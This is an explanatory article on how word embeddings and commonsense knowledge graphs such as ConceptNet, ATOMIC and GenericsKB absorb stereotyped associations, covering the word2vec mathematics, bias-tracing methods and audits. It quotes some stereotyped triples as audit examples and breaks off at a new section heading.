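# Stereotyped associations in word embeddings and commonsense knowledge graphs: how they get in and how far they can be removed

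## What are word embeddings, commonsense knowledge graphs and stereotyped associations?

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A computer learns the list from large amounts of text, and words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists. A commonsense knowledge graph is a database of everyday facts written as short statements, such as "a dog has a tail". Engineers use both to give software the knowledge about words and the world that people take for granted. Both also contain stereotypes that come from the people whose text and answers were used to build them. For example, the embedding for "lawyer" may be close to the one for "dishonest", and a knowledge graph may include the statement "lawyers are dishonest". Search engines, recommenders and other programs that use these resources can then repeat the stereotype or act on it.

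### Words as vectors

A list of numbers of this kind is a vector, and one can picture it as an arrow pointing away from a common origin. Real embeddings mostly have a few hundred numbers per word, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Take these invented vectors:

- lawyer = (2, 2, 1)
- judge = (2, 1, 2)
- banana = (−2, 2, 1)

The usual measure of how closely two words are associated is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

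cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For "lawyer" and "judge" that gives 2×2 + 2×1 + 1×2 = 8. The bottom line multiplies the two lengths. The length of "lawyer" is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, and "judge" has the same length, so the cosine similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. For "lawyer" and "banana", the dot product is only 1 and the similarity is about 0.11. A value of 1 means two arrows point the same way, 0 that they are at a right angle, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Length doesn't affect the cosine, so many systems scale every vector to length 1 beforehand. The dot product then equals the cosine. Malashenko, Jarsky and colleagues (2026) compare Russian sentences this way in *StaRSE*.

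None of the three numbers has a label such as "profession" or "fruit". An embedding records information about a word through which other words are near it and which are far away, so there is no single entry where one could find a stereotype and delete it. A cosine also doesn't show why two words are close. "Lawyer" could end up close to "dishonest" because writers call lawyers dishonest, or because court reports are full of lawyers who call witnesses dishonest, and the cosine would look the same in both cases.

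### Static embeddings, contextual embeddings and embedders

Word2vec, GloVe and fastText are the best-known static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Word2vec, introduced by Google researchers in 2013, trains a neural network to predict words from their neighbours. GloVe, released by Stanford in 2014, starts from counts of how often words occur near each other. *Tracing the Evolution of Word Embedding Techniques in Natural Language Processing* (2026) explains that fastText also uses the pieces of each word, so it can produce a vector even for a word missing from the training text. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) describes the standard releases, which all have 300 numbers per word. The word2vec release covers three million words and phrases and was trained on about 100 billion tokens (roughly, words) of Google News. A common GloVe release covers 400,000 words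 and was trained on 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and newswire.

Static word embeddings give each word a single vector, even if the word has several meanings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "bank", whose vector has to blend the place that holds money with the side of a river. Contextual models such as BERT and the GPT family compute a new vector for each occurrence from the words around it, so the two meanings get different vectors. This also makes stereotypes harder to measure. The static vector for "lawyer" condenses every use of the word in the training text, and researchers can find its neighbours directly from the table of vectors. With a contextual model, they must first choose a sentence containing the word, and that choice affects the result.

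An embedder produces one vector for a whole sentence or document. In 2026, most people encounter embeddings in this form, usually without knowing it. Malashenko and colleagues list its uses as semantic search, clustering, recommendation and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches relevant documents and passes them to a language model. The strongest embedders are contextual, and some handle more than text. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes one that places text, images and sound in a single space. AWS News' *Improving order history search using semantic search with Amazon OpenSearch Service* (2026) describes how Amazon switched to an embedding model for searching past orders. Keyword matching could not handle a query like "healthy drinks" unless those exact words appeared in a product's listing.

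Static embeddings remain in use mainly because they need little computation. StaRSE, a static model, averages stored vectors for the pieces of a sentence. It occupies 11.3 MiB and takes 0.08 milliseconds per sentence on an ordinary processor, compared with 1.43 for the contextual encoder closest to it in quality. On a Russian benchmark where that encoder scores about 54, StaRSE scores 2.6 points lower. It was built from the table of vectors that a BERT model uses to represent its input, so a contextual model also starts from static embeddings.

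Researchers also choose static vectors on purpose. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) uses GloVe because shuffling a text leaves each word's vector unchanged, which keeps the comparison clean. Stanford published new GloVe vectors in 2025. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) point out in *A New Pair of GloVes* that the 2014 set had no entry for "covid". The older Wikipedia and newswire vectors also lacked "nonbinary", "latinx" and "transwoman", so they could hold no associations with those words. However, about 74% of the text behind the updated Wikipedia and newswire set is news from 1994 to 2010. A second, larger set draws nearly a third of its text from Reddit. Embeddings reflect the habits of the people who wrote their source text, and the two sets draw on quite different groups of writers.

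### Everyday facts as triples

A knowledge graph stores statements rather than positions, each written as a triple of subject, relation and object. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2017), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, write "a dog has a tail" as (dog, HasA, tail). The same graph contains (car, UsedFor, driving), (driving, FormOf, drive) and (drive, HasPrerequisite, have license). The object of each triple is the subject of the next, so a program can follow them from cars to driving licences, although no single statement connects the two.

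Liu, Cohn and Frermann (2021), in *Commonsense Knowledge in Word Associations and ConceptNet*, describe commonsense knowledge as basic, shared facts that people rarely communicate explicitly. A program that learns only from text may therefore miss these facts, so the builders of knowledge graphs set out to collect them, partly by asking people directly.

ConceptNet is the broadest of the well-known graphs. It is meant to help language software with the meanings behind words. Version 5.5 connects more than 8 million words and phrases with 21 million links, using 36 core relations, and has at least 10,000 entries in each of 83 languages. The number of links is a little misleading, because 18.1 million of them come from the dictionary Wiktionary. Much of what distinguishes the graph comes from volunteers, who contributed everyday knowledge through the crowdsourced Open Mind Common Sense project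 and online games. Speer and colleagues also combined the graph with word2vec and GloVe to make a set of vectors called ConceptNet Numberbatch, which can pick up stereotypes from the training text, the graph or both.

ATOMIC is about events. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018), in *ATOMIC*, took 24,313 short event descriptions from stories, books and other text, replaced the people in them with "PersonX" and "PersonY", and paid crowdworkers to write what would probably come before, after and with each event. This produced 877,108 if-then triples under nine relations, meant to let programs reason about causes, effects and states of mind. For example, if PersonX compliments PersonY, PersonY will smile. One relation, xAttr, records how an observer would see PersonX, such as "lawful" or "responsible" for someone who calls the police. Each of its 143,176 triples is a judgement of character from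 a single act. A second edition, ATOMIC 2020, has 1.33 million statements and 23 relations, according to NYU's *Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, which also lists a variant that researchers extracted from the language model GPT-3.

GenericsKB is, strictly speaking, a collection of sentences. To build it, Bhakthavatsalam, Anastasiades and Clark (2020) sifted about 1.7 billion sentences, most of them from a 2001 crawl of .edu websites, and kept some 3.4 million general statements such as "Trees remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere". They wanted fuller statements than triples allow, for use in question answering and explanation. They also counted the English triples in ConceptNet, leaving out synonyms, word forms and loose relatedness, and found a much smaller core of roughly one million that express claims about the world.

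### Are the graphs still in use?

Large language models now hold much of this commonsense knowledge, so people no longer need ConceptNet for simple facts, such as that dogs have tails. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this but still argues for curated knowledge, because what a language model has learned is implicit and comes without formal guarantees, whereas people can inspect and check a written statement. The paper also criticizes ConceptNet's format, describing triples as awkward or too inexpressive for general knowledge.

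The graphs still have a smaller role, mostly where someone wants to see the reasoning. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) uses ConceptNet 5.7 to trace why one sentence follows from another. It limits the most connected entries to 64 neighbours so that a word like "man" does not appear in every explanation. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) uses ATOMIC as test data, and *MGen* (2025) used sentences from GenericsKB to train the classifier used to build a newer collection. The graphs' contents are ageing. Even the raw data for ConceptNet 5.8, a later version than the one in the NLI study, date from April 2020.

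*ConceptBot* (Leanza, Moroncelli and colleagues, 2025) is a robot planner that combines a commonsense knowledge graph with embeddings. It looks up each object in ConceptNet, turns the triples it finds into vectors, and keeps those whose cosine similarity to a property of interest exceeds 0.75. For the object "apple" and the keyword "hungry", "eating" passes with 0.81 and "adam eve" fails with 0.74. The triples that pass go into the prompt of a language model, which plans the robot's movements. On tasks that involved some danger, the system succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 15% for an earlier planner without the graph.

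Amazon reverses the relationship by having a language model write the graph. In its COSMO system, the model proposes reasons why customers who searched for one thing bought another, and human annotators and classifiers filter the proposals. Amazon Science's *Building commonsense knowledge graphs to aid product recommendation* gives the example of a search for shoes for pregnant women, which yields the triple (pregnant, require, slip-resistant). Adding such triples raised a standard relevance score by 60% over the best alternative, or by 28% once the engineers had also trained the models on the task. *COSMO* reports that the graph contains millions of statements in 18 product categories and is used in Amazon's search navigation. A shop wants such a graph to include statements about what different kinds of people need, but the format does not distinguish useful statements from stereotypes.

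### How a prejudice passes for common knowledge

"Birds fly" is a generic sentence, a statement about a category that doesn't specify how many members it covers. It counts as true in ordinary English even though penguins and newly hatched chicks cannot fly, while "All birds fly" is false. Generics are useful in commonsense databases because very little everyday knowledge holds without exception, and a database limited to strictly true statements would be nearly empty. But Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Penguins Don't Fly*, observe that these databases rarely list the exceptions.

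"Lawyers are dishonest" has the same grammatical form as "birds fly", and a single counterexample refutes neither. Someone who believes the claim about lawyers can treat an honest one as an exception, like a penguin among birds. The sentence also doesn't specify how many lawyers it covers, or whether it is based on evidence or on old jokes. Written as a triple, (lawyer, HasProperty, dishonest), it has the same form as (knife, HasProperty, sharp). None of ConceptNet's 36 relations can express "some" or "most".

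The filters used to build GenericsKB had a sensible purpose, but they can also favour stereotypes. To find statements that stand on their own, Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues discarded sentences with negations or with modal verbs such as "would" and "could". Those rules remove "Lawyers are not dishonest" and "Lawyers could be dishonest" but keep "Lawyers are dishonest". A second step offers some protection. Crowdworkers judged whether each of 10,000 sample sentences expressed a "useful, general truth", with instructions to reject subjective ones, and a classifier trained on their judgments scored the rest. Two workers agreed only about 70% of the time, so this check is only moderately reliable, and audits have since found stereotypes in both GenericsKB and ConceptNet.

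A stereotyped association is a link between a social group and a trait, role or value that a system applies to the group's members in general. Kraft and Usbeck (2022), in *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, a survey of social bias in knowledge graphs, use the dishonest lawyer as their example of such overgeneralization. The harm comes when a system applies the association to an individual. ConceptBot applies its general knowledge about knives to every knife it sees, and if one is blunt, the robot has only been too careful. But a program that judges a particular lawyer by the triple about lawyers has prejudged a person.

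Accurate data can also lead to stereotyped associations. Kraft and Usbeck note that a graph in which every US president is male is correct as a historical record. A program that infers from it that a woman cannot or will not become president is wrongly treating that history as a rule.

### Two kinds of harm

Researchers divide the resulting harms into two kinds, a distinction Kraft and Usbeck take from earlier work by Solon Barocas and colleagues. Allocational harm is an unfair distribution of opportunities or resources, such as jobs, loans or services. It occurs, for example, if an employer ranks applications with an embedder that puts "engineer" closer to men's names than to women's, and women miss interviews as a result. Representational harm occurs when a system insults a group, distorts it or leaves it out altogether. A writing assistant that makes every lawyer in its stories a crook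 causes this kind of harm, even if no lawyer loses a client because of it.

One association can do both, but the evidence for each differs. An auditor can count interviews and loans. Depiction is harder to measure, so researchers use proxies, such as a classifier that labels sentences about a group as positive, negative or neutral. The distance between two vectors is even less direct evidence of how people are treated. It can show that an embedding contains a stereotype, but whether anyone is turned down for a job because of it depends on the system that uses the embedding.

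## How do word embeddings learn stereotypes from text?

Word embeddings learn only from how often words appear near each other in text. If "programmer" appears near "he" more often than near "she", the vectors reflect that, just as they reflect that "bark" appears near "dog". For one popular training method, a short calculation gives the size of the difference.

### From counts to vectors

The method is word2vec's skip-gram with negative sampling. A program moves through the text and pairs each word with its neighbours, for example the two words on either side. In "the programmer said he was tired", it pairs "programmer" with "the", "said" and "he", then moves on to "said". Every word has two vectors, one for when it is the centre word and one for when it is a neighbour, or context word.

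For each pair in the text, the program adjusts the two vectors to raise their dot product. If it did nothing else, all the dot products would keep rising, so it also pairs the centre word with k random contexts, called negative samples, and lowers those dot products. The size of each adjustment depends on the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns a dot product x into a probability that the pair came from the text. If a pair already has a high probability, the program raises its dot product only slightly when the pair is real, but lowers it a lot when the pair is random.

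In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where the pushes balance. Write #(w, c) for the number of times word w occurs with context c, #(w) and #(c) for their separate totals, and |D| for the number of pairs in the whole text. Over the whole text, the two pushes on the dot product x = w · c are:

- upwards, from real pairs: #(w, c) × σ(−x)
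- downwards, from random pairs: k × #(w) × #(c) / |D| × σ(x)

Training settles where the two are equal. Because σ(x)/σ(−x) equals e^x, that happens when

e^x = #(w, c) × |D| / (k × #(w) × #(c))

and taking logarithms gives

w · c = log[ #(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) ] − log k

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would if words appeared in random order. A PMI of 0 means they occur together exactly as often as chance would predict, and a negative PMI means they occur together less often.

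Now take the same word w with two contexts, "he" and "she", and subtract one dot product from the other. The terms log k, |D| and #(w) are the same in both, so they cancel:

w · (he − she) = log[ #(w, he) / #(he) ] − log[ #(w, she) / #(she) ] = log[ P(w | he) / P(w | she) ]

Here P(w | he) is the fraction of pairs with the context word "he" that have w as the centre word. Suppose that "he" fills 1,000,000 context slots in a text collection and "she" fills 500,000, and that "programmer" occurs 300 times with "he" and 50 times with "she". The rates are 300 and 100 per million, a threefold difference, so the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. The raw counts differ sixfold, but a factor of two arises because "he" fills twice as many context slots as "she". A word that occurs 200 times with "he" and 100 times with "she" would have a gap of zero.

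The same formula applies to "grandfather", which also leans towards "he". "Grandfather" is male by definition and the other word isn't, but the counts don't show this difference.

### Where real vectors depart from the ideal

The derivation assumes that every dot product can take its own value, which would need far more dimensions than anyone uses. Levy and Goldberg trained on English Wikipedia, about 1.5 billion words, with a vocabulary of 189,533. That makes about 36 billion possible pairs of word and context, but two sets of 500-number vectors contain only about 190 million numbers, so they can't fit every pair exactly. With vectors of that size, the training objective ended up between 6% and 36% away from its best possible value, depending on k. Errors on rare pairs also affect the objective less than errors on common ones, so the vectors would fit the 50 co-occurrences of "programmer"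 with "she" less closely than the 300 with "he".

Word2vec also raises each word's count to the power 3/4 before drawing negative samples, which makes common words a little rarer among them. In the example, this changes the gap from ln 6 − ln 2 to ln 6 − 0.75 × ln 2, or from 1.10 to 1.27. The word that occurs 200 times with "he" and 100 times with "she", which was neutral before, now leans towards "he" by 0.17. In this idealised calculation, the setting shifts every word slightly towards "he" when "he" is the more common pronoun.

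In any real text, many word pairs never occur together, which causes a different problem. Their PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, and no finite vector can match that.

The most important departure is that most users keep the centre-word vectors and throw the context vectors away, so "he minus she" is the difference between two centre-word vectors. Two words get similar centre-word vectors when they have similar neighbours, whether or not they ever appear together. "Programmer" could lean towards "he" because both often appear near "his", "guy" or "beard". In practice, training does bring similar words together, although Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that it does. The ratio of P(w | he) to P(w | she) is therefore a good guide to why a published vector leans towards "he" or "she", but it doesn't predict exactly how far.

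What do vectors learn when they have too few dimensions for the exact solution? Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced word2vec's objective with a close approximation that they could solve completely. Their model fits a table with one entry for each pair of words i and j:

(P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

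This is the pair's relative deviation from chance. It behaves much like PMI for ordinary pairs but has a minimum of −2, for pairs that never occur. A model with 200 dimensions learns the table's 200 strongest patterns one at a time, from strongest to weakest. On Wikipedia, the first three patterns were the broad topics of biography, government and geography. Vectors calculated directly from this table answered 66.3% of a standard set of analogy questions correctly, compared with 68.0% for word2vec and 8.4% for the usual least-squares fit to plain PMI.

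An association is therefore most likely to survive this compression if it is part of a pattern that many words share. One odd sentence about a programmer will mostly disappear, but not a habit of writing about men and women differently that is repeated across thousands of words.

### Why the differences line up

Gender is one such pattern. The vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" points in roughly the same direction as "king" minus "queen", so we can speak of a gender direction. Karkada and colleagues found that, within a family of such word pairs, the differences behave like one shared signal plus random noise for each pair. Adding dimensions to the vectors at first captures more of the signal, but later adds mostly noise.

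Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, proposed a reason for the shared signal. In their model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or not and royal or not, and each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others. The probability that two words occur together is then a product with one factor per attribute. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing one attribute changes only one term of the sum. "King" and "queen" differ in gender alone, and so do "man" and "woman". For any neighbouring word χ, this gives

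log[ P(χ | king) / P(χ | queen) ] = log[ P(χ | man) / P(χ | woman) ]

Both pairs differ in the same way with respect to every possible neighbour, so their difference vectors are the same. Real words fit the model less neatly. It doesn't account for words with several meanings, and "programmer" is neither masculine nor feminine in the way that "king" and "queen" are. But a word whose neighbours partly resemble those of masculine words should end up partway along the same line, so an occupation can become associated with a gender.

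The direction is also hard to remove. Korchinski and colleagues took co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia and zeroed those between paired words, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Accuracy on the analogies barely fell, and their model explains why. With eight attributes, there are 256 possible words and 65,536 entries in the co-occurrence table, and zeroing the pairs changes only 256 of those entries. All the others still contain the distinction, because masculine and feminine words still have different neighbours.

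Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the same robustness in the vectors for the twelve months, which form a circle both in word embeddings and inside large language models. In embeddings of moderate size, the circle survives even after every sentence that names two months is removed. Time of year affects how people use many other words, and those words are enough to recover the order of the months. Neither paper tests stereotypes, but both suggest that "she" and "nurse" would stay close together even if someone deleted every sentence containing both words.

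### What skews the text

If embeddings follow the text, they also pick up the ways it misrepresents the world. One distortion is reporting bias, which is people's tendency to mention what is unusual or important and leave out what everyone expects. Rudinger's seminar talk *Bias in Text* (2017) summarised earlier work on this by Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme. People write "a blue pencil" but rarely "a yellow pencil", because an American reader already assumes that a pencil is yellow. Reports of a forest fire count the people it killed but not the chipmunks. What writers leave out also varies by genre, since a sports magazine and a financial newspaper assume different things of their readers.

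Counting mentions can therefore give strange results. KNEXT, a program that extracts general facts from text, found 107 pieces of evidence that the earth revolves around the sun and 50 that the sun revolves around the earth. The correct claim had more evidence, but treating the counts as probabilities would give the false one a nearly one-in-three chance of being true.

Reporting bias can strengthen or weaken stereotyped associations. Writers may specify "male nurse" because they expect nurses to be women, so "male" appears with "nurse" more often than the number of male nurses would justify. But a writer who refers back to a nurse in English usually has to choose a gendered pronoun, even when the gender is predictable, so "she" still accumulates near "nurse". Two lists of gendered words could therefore produce different measurements of the same occupation's gender association.

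Some kinds of writing are also far more common online than in the rest of life. Luminoso, a text-analysis company that uses ConceptNet in its products, separates this problem from the past inequalities reflected in any old text. Those inequalities partly explain why an embedding connects "surgeon" with men. Other associations come from the choice of pages in the collection, because a large number of web pages are pornography. These pages use ordinary words for people to attract visitors, and the surrounding text is often misogynistic. In posts gathered under ConceptNet's *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017), the developers list "girlfriend", "teen" and "Asian" as words that pick up unsuitable associations this way, many of them insults. The developers don't estimate how much of the training text is pornographic or how far it shifts the embeddings of these words.

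The same posts describe a program that Robyn Speer, who led ConceptNet, built to judge restaurant reviews from word embeddings. It ranked Mexican restaurants too low, though neither the star ratings nor the text of the reviews justified the low scores. Speer traced the problem to the word "Mexican", which web authors often use together with "illegal" when they write about immigration. Both words also come directly before "immigrants", so they share a neighbouring word even when they appear in separate sentences. The program had learned that "illegal" is negative, and the embedding for "Mexican" was close enough that the program treated it as somewhat negative too.

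Speer later reproduced the effect with standard parts. A classifier trained on GloVe vectors and a public list of positive and negative words classified 95% of new words correctly. It scored "Let's go get Italian food" at 2.04, the same sentence with "Chinese" at 1.41, and with "Mexican" at 0.39. The score is an average over the words, and only one word changes, so the difference comes entirely from that word's vector. The explanation through "illegal" is plausible, but Speer gives no counts to confirm it.

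### Tracing an association to single documents

Confirming an explanation of this kind requires tracing an association to the texts it came from. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to do this for GloVe. The method uses a bias score, here from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares, for example, how closely science and arts words are associated with male and female ones. A document's contribution is the score of the embedding trained on the full collection minus the score of one trained without that document. A positive contribution means the document adds to the stereotype, and a negative one means it works against it.

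Brunet and colleagues estimate how removing each document would change the embedding, because retraining it once per document would take far too long. GloVe's table of co-occurrence counts is the sum of one table per document, so removing a document means subtracting its table. Influence functions, a statistical technique, then approximate how the small change in counts would shift the finished vectors.

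In its general form, the technique still requires too much computation. It uses a square matrix with 2V(D + 1) rows, where V is the number of words in the vocabulary and D the number of dimensions. McGovern (2021), in *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, used the method on 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 44,806 and 75 dimensions. For that small collection, the matrix would have about 6.8 million rows. Brunet and colleagues avoid it by treating everything except the centre-word vectors as fixed, which splits the matrix into separate blocks, one for each word. With 75 dimensions, each block is only 75 by 75. The program also recalculates only the vectors for words that the bias test uses, and McGovern's science and arts test uses 32.

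Brunet and colleagues applied this method to Simple English Wikipedia and to *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. To check the estimates, they removed sets of influential documents, trained new embeddings and compared the actual change in the score with the prediction. They report that the predictions were extremely accurate and that the method found influential documents much more efficiently than the alternatives they tried. McGovern's experiment gives some further support, since reweighting documents by their estimated influence, without removing any, lowered the science and arts score from 0.577 to 0.461.

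However, the approximation assigns a contribution of exactly zero to any document that contains none of the test words, even though such a document helps determine how all the other words relate to one another. The work on analogies suggests that this indirect evidence matters a great deal in total, while the close match with retraining suggests that it matters little for the particular documents the method picks out. Both can be true, since the indirect evidence may be spread so thinly that no single document has much of it. Each contribution is also specific to one test. An article that has no effect on the link between science and men could still have a large effect on the link between "Mexican" and "illegal".

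### Do embeddings mirror society or exaggerate it?

In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues compared embeddings with US census data. They averaged the vectors of words for women and of words for men, then scored each occupation by how much closer its vector was to one average than to the other. In the Google News vectors, this score explained 46% of the variation in women's share of occupations in 2015, with the shares on a logarithmic scale. Occupations with about equal numbers of women and men were about equally close to both averages.

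The match also held over time. Garg and colleagues used nine embeddings, each trained on American text from a single decade between 1910 and 1990, and in every one found a significant correlation between occupations' gender lean and women's share of the workforce in the census. A given lean corresponded to roughly the same share in every decade. For example, occupations with a lean of 0.05 towards men had a workforce that was about 12% women. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average lean of occupations towards men shrank as women entered them. Scores for ethnic groups also correlated with the census, though more weakly for Asian Americans than for Hispanic Americans. The occupations closest to Asian surnames in the Google News vectors included "professor", "physicist" and "engineer", and those closest to Hispanic surnames included "housekeeper" and "janitor".

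Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison across places in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*. They trained separate embeddings on English-language tweets from 99 countries and from the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. The paper was posted as a preprint in January 2026, but the work dates from about 2019 and uses tweets from 2018, so it describes older embeddings. In countries where words about government leaned more towards women, women tended to have more political power, and the lean explained 28% of the variation in an international index of women's political power. Within the United States, the pay gap was wider where words such as "dangerous" and "toxic" leaned towards women, and this lean explained 51% of the variation. None of the four sets of random words tested explained more than 9%.

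These results are weaker evidence than Garg and colleagues' census comparison. Because Friedman and colleagues tested many word sets against 23 different statistics, some high figures would appear by chance. English tweets also represent some of the 99 countries poorly, and Mauritius contributed only 98,000 tweets. The training method mattered as well. On the same US tweets, the link between threat words and pay explained 61% of the variation with word2vec's skip-gram but only 30% with GloVe.

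None of these correlations shows whether embeddings exaggerate. Two quantities can be correlated even if one overstates every difference, and a distance between vectors has no natural unit to compare with a percentage of workers. Garg and colleagues found a better test by also measuring the stereotype itself, using online workers' ratings of how strongly people associate each occupation with women or men. For occupations with both ratings and census data, the ratings explained 66% of the variation in the embedding's lean, and the census explained 41%. When the researchers put both into one regression, the ratings still predicted the lean, but the census figures added nothing detectable.

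Actual employment may still have an influence of its own. Stereotypes and employment are so closely correlated that their effects can be hard to separate with a regression, and the raters may not have been typical Americans. But where the two differ, the embedding tends to match the stereotype. Occupations that people considered more feminine than their share of women workers would suggest were generally also closer to women's words than that share would suggest, with a correlation of 0.65 between the two discrepancies.

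## How do stereotypes get into commonsense knowledge graphs and the models trained on them?

A commonsense knowledge graph can pick up a stereotype from a single person who types it in, whereas a word embedding absorbs one from thousands of sentences, few of which state it outright. Builders of these graphs have collected statements from volunteers, websites, paid crowdworkers and, more recently, language models. None of these methods reliably distinguishes common knowledge from beliefs that many people hold.

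### Volunteers and dictionaries

Much of the everyday knowledge in ConceptNet comes from Open Mind Common Sense, a website that MIT's Media Lab started in 1999. *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* (Singh, 2002) describes about 25 activities for visitors, who needed no expertise. They could describe a photo, explain a short story or complete a sentence such as "A hammer is for ____". By 2002 some 8,000 people had contributed about 400,000 pieces of knowledge. Statements about properties of people made up 4.8% of the total, or roughly 19,000.

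The site encouraged simple sentences that a child could understand. This works well for "Cats are mammals" but discourages the qualifications that a fair statement about a group of people usually needs. *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), an audit of ConceptNet and GenericsKB, gives examples from ConceptNet that include (church, UsedFor, brain washing), an obscene triple about what a "lady" is used for, and (grandmother, CapableOf, forward numerous annoying prayer emails). The last reads like a complaint about one grandmother, but the graph stores it as a fact about grandmothers in general.

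Contributors also disagree about what is common knowledge. Kraft and Usbeck describe a 2019 experiment by Demartini in which crowdworkers gave conflicting answers when asked whether Catalonia is part of Spain. Demartini suggested asking contributors for evidence and recording their backgrounds, so that others could see where a claim came from.

Most of ConceptNet's links come from Wiktionary, and a dictionary has to cover insults and outdated expressions because people use them. Mehrabi and colleagues found "weaker sex", for example, among the negative phrases linked to "female". They also list the triple (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest). RelatedTo means only that two terms have some connection, so this triple could come from a volunteer's opinion of lawyers or from the wording of a dictionary entry. Their audit doesn't trace individual triples to their sources.

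### Sentences from websites

GenericsKB contains sentences written for other purposes. Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues selected them with 27 hand-written rules, which favour sentences that begin with a bare plural ("Dogs are ...") and reject those that begin with "a" or "the". People often state stereotypes as bare plurals. The rules also reject sentences with personal pronouns, so "He thinks lawyers are crooks" would fail while "Lawyers are crooks" could pass, even though only the first sentence presents the claim as someone's opinion.

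Each entry includes the sentences before and after it, so a reader can check whether the author was joking or quoting someone, but a program that uses only the main sentence can't. One joke that remained in the collection is that democracy is four wolves and a lamb voting on lunch. Two annotators checked 100 sentences from GenericsKB-Best, the higher-quality part of the collection, and accepted 85% as useful general truths. GenericsKB-Best also contains the claims that lawyers are a "registered menace to society" and that Chinese people are very reclusive.

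### Paid workers and language models

Sap and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write ATOMIC's inferences. Up to three workers answered each question about an event, and each could give up to four answers. Replacing names with "PersonX" removed one cue to gender and ethnicity, but the event itself can still prompt a stereotype. For example, a worker might read that PersonX is looking after a baby and imagine a woman.

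Other workers checked whether the answers were valid. They accepted 86% of all answers and 95% of those about how PersonX would feel, but only 78% of those about how others would see PersonX, the lowest rate for any of the nine relations. Judgements of character were therefore the least widely shared part of the graph. This kind of check can catch odd answers, but not prejudices that the writer and the checkers share.

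Language models can write far more triples for less money. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3 to write a graph in the style of ATOMIC. They collected 100 good events from the human-written graph and showed the model ten at a time, and it produced 165,000 new ones. A smaller version of GPT-3 then wrote ten inferences for each event under each of seven relations. After removing duplicates, they had 6.46 million triples for about $6,000. They estimated that the 609,000 human-written triples under the same relations had cost about $40,000.

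This method can hide where an association came from. GPT-3 gave better inferences when the event contained an ordinary name instead of "X", so West and colleagues inserted names during generation and removed them afterwards. Readers can't tell from the finished triple whether a name influenced the inference. Some events still reveal gender, such as "X steals his grandfather's sword". The graph has 884,318 triples about how others see X, nearly eight times as many as the human-written graph, but they use only about 8,000 different descriptions, compared with 11,000 in the human-written graph. A separate classifier, trained on human judgements, filtered out triples that seemed incorrect. Like ATOMIC's checkers, it would tend to accept a stereotype that the judges found plausible.

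Nobody seems to have audited a graph written by a language model for stereotypes. The closest evidence comes from audits of the models themselves. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, found in 1.9 billion data points that models favour Western and wealthier countries, and that larger models do so more strongly. A graph written by such a model could contain the same bias.

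### Adding stereotypes on purpose

Some researchers wanted to include stereotypes in the graph, labeled as stereotypes. In *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text*, Herdağdelen and Baroni (2011) argued that software dealing with people should have information about what people expect of women and men, whether or not those expectations are right. Without labels, these beliefs would go unnoticed among ordinary facts. A journal had accepted the paper by February 2011, but it reached a preprint server only in 2025.

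They took 49,754 actions from Open Mind Common Sense, such as "become nurse", and looked for them in two collections of text. One was 11 million English tweets by users whose gender they guessed from first names. The other was a two-billion-word crawl of British websites, where they assigned each action to the nearest "he", "she" or first name to its left. If n is the number of times an action occurs, m the number of those that are male, and p the male share for all actions together, the score is

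s = (m − np) / √(np(1 − p))

If p is one half, an action that occurs 100 times, 60 of them male, scores (60 − 50)/5 = 2. A positive score means the action leans male, and a negative score means it leans female.

To find out whether these scores match stereotypes, they had 112 people rate a sample of actions from −2 (typically feminine) to 2 (typically masculine). "Become nurse" averaged −2 and "catch football" 2. Across the 441 usable actions, no version of the score correlated with the ratings above 0.35. The correlation of 0.47 that the paper highlights applies only to the 231 actions for which both collections leaned toward the same gender.

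The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.19, partly because they measure different things. Tweets show what women and men talk about, while the websites show what writers report them doing. Men tweeted more about getting assistance, which the raters considered feminine, and women tweeted more about wanting revenge, which the raters considered masculine. Counting who mentions an action is therefore a poor way to learn what people believe about it. The results could still have supported triples that describe a belief as a belief, but ConceptNet's core relations cannot express such triples.

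### An audit of 329 groups

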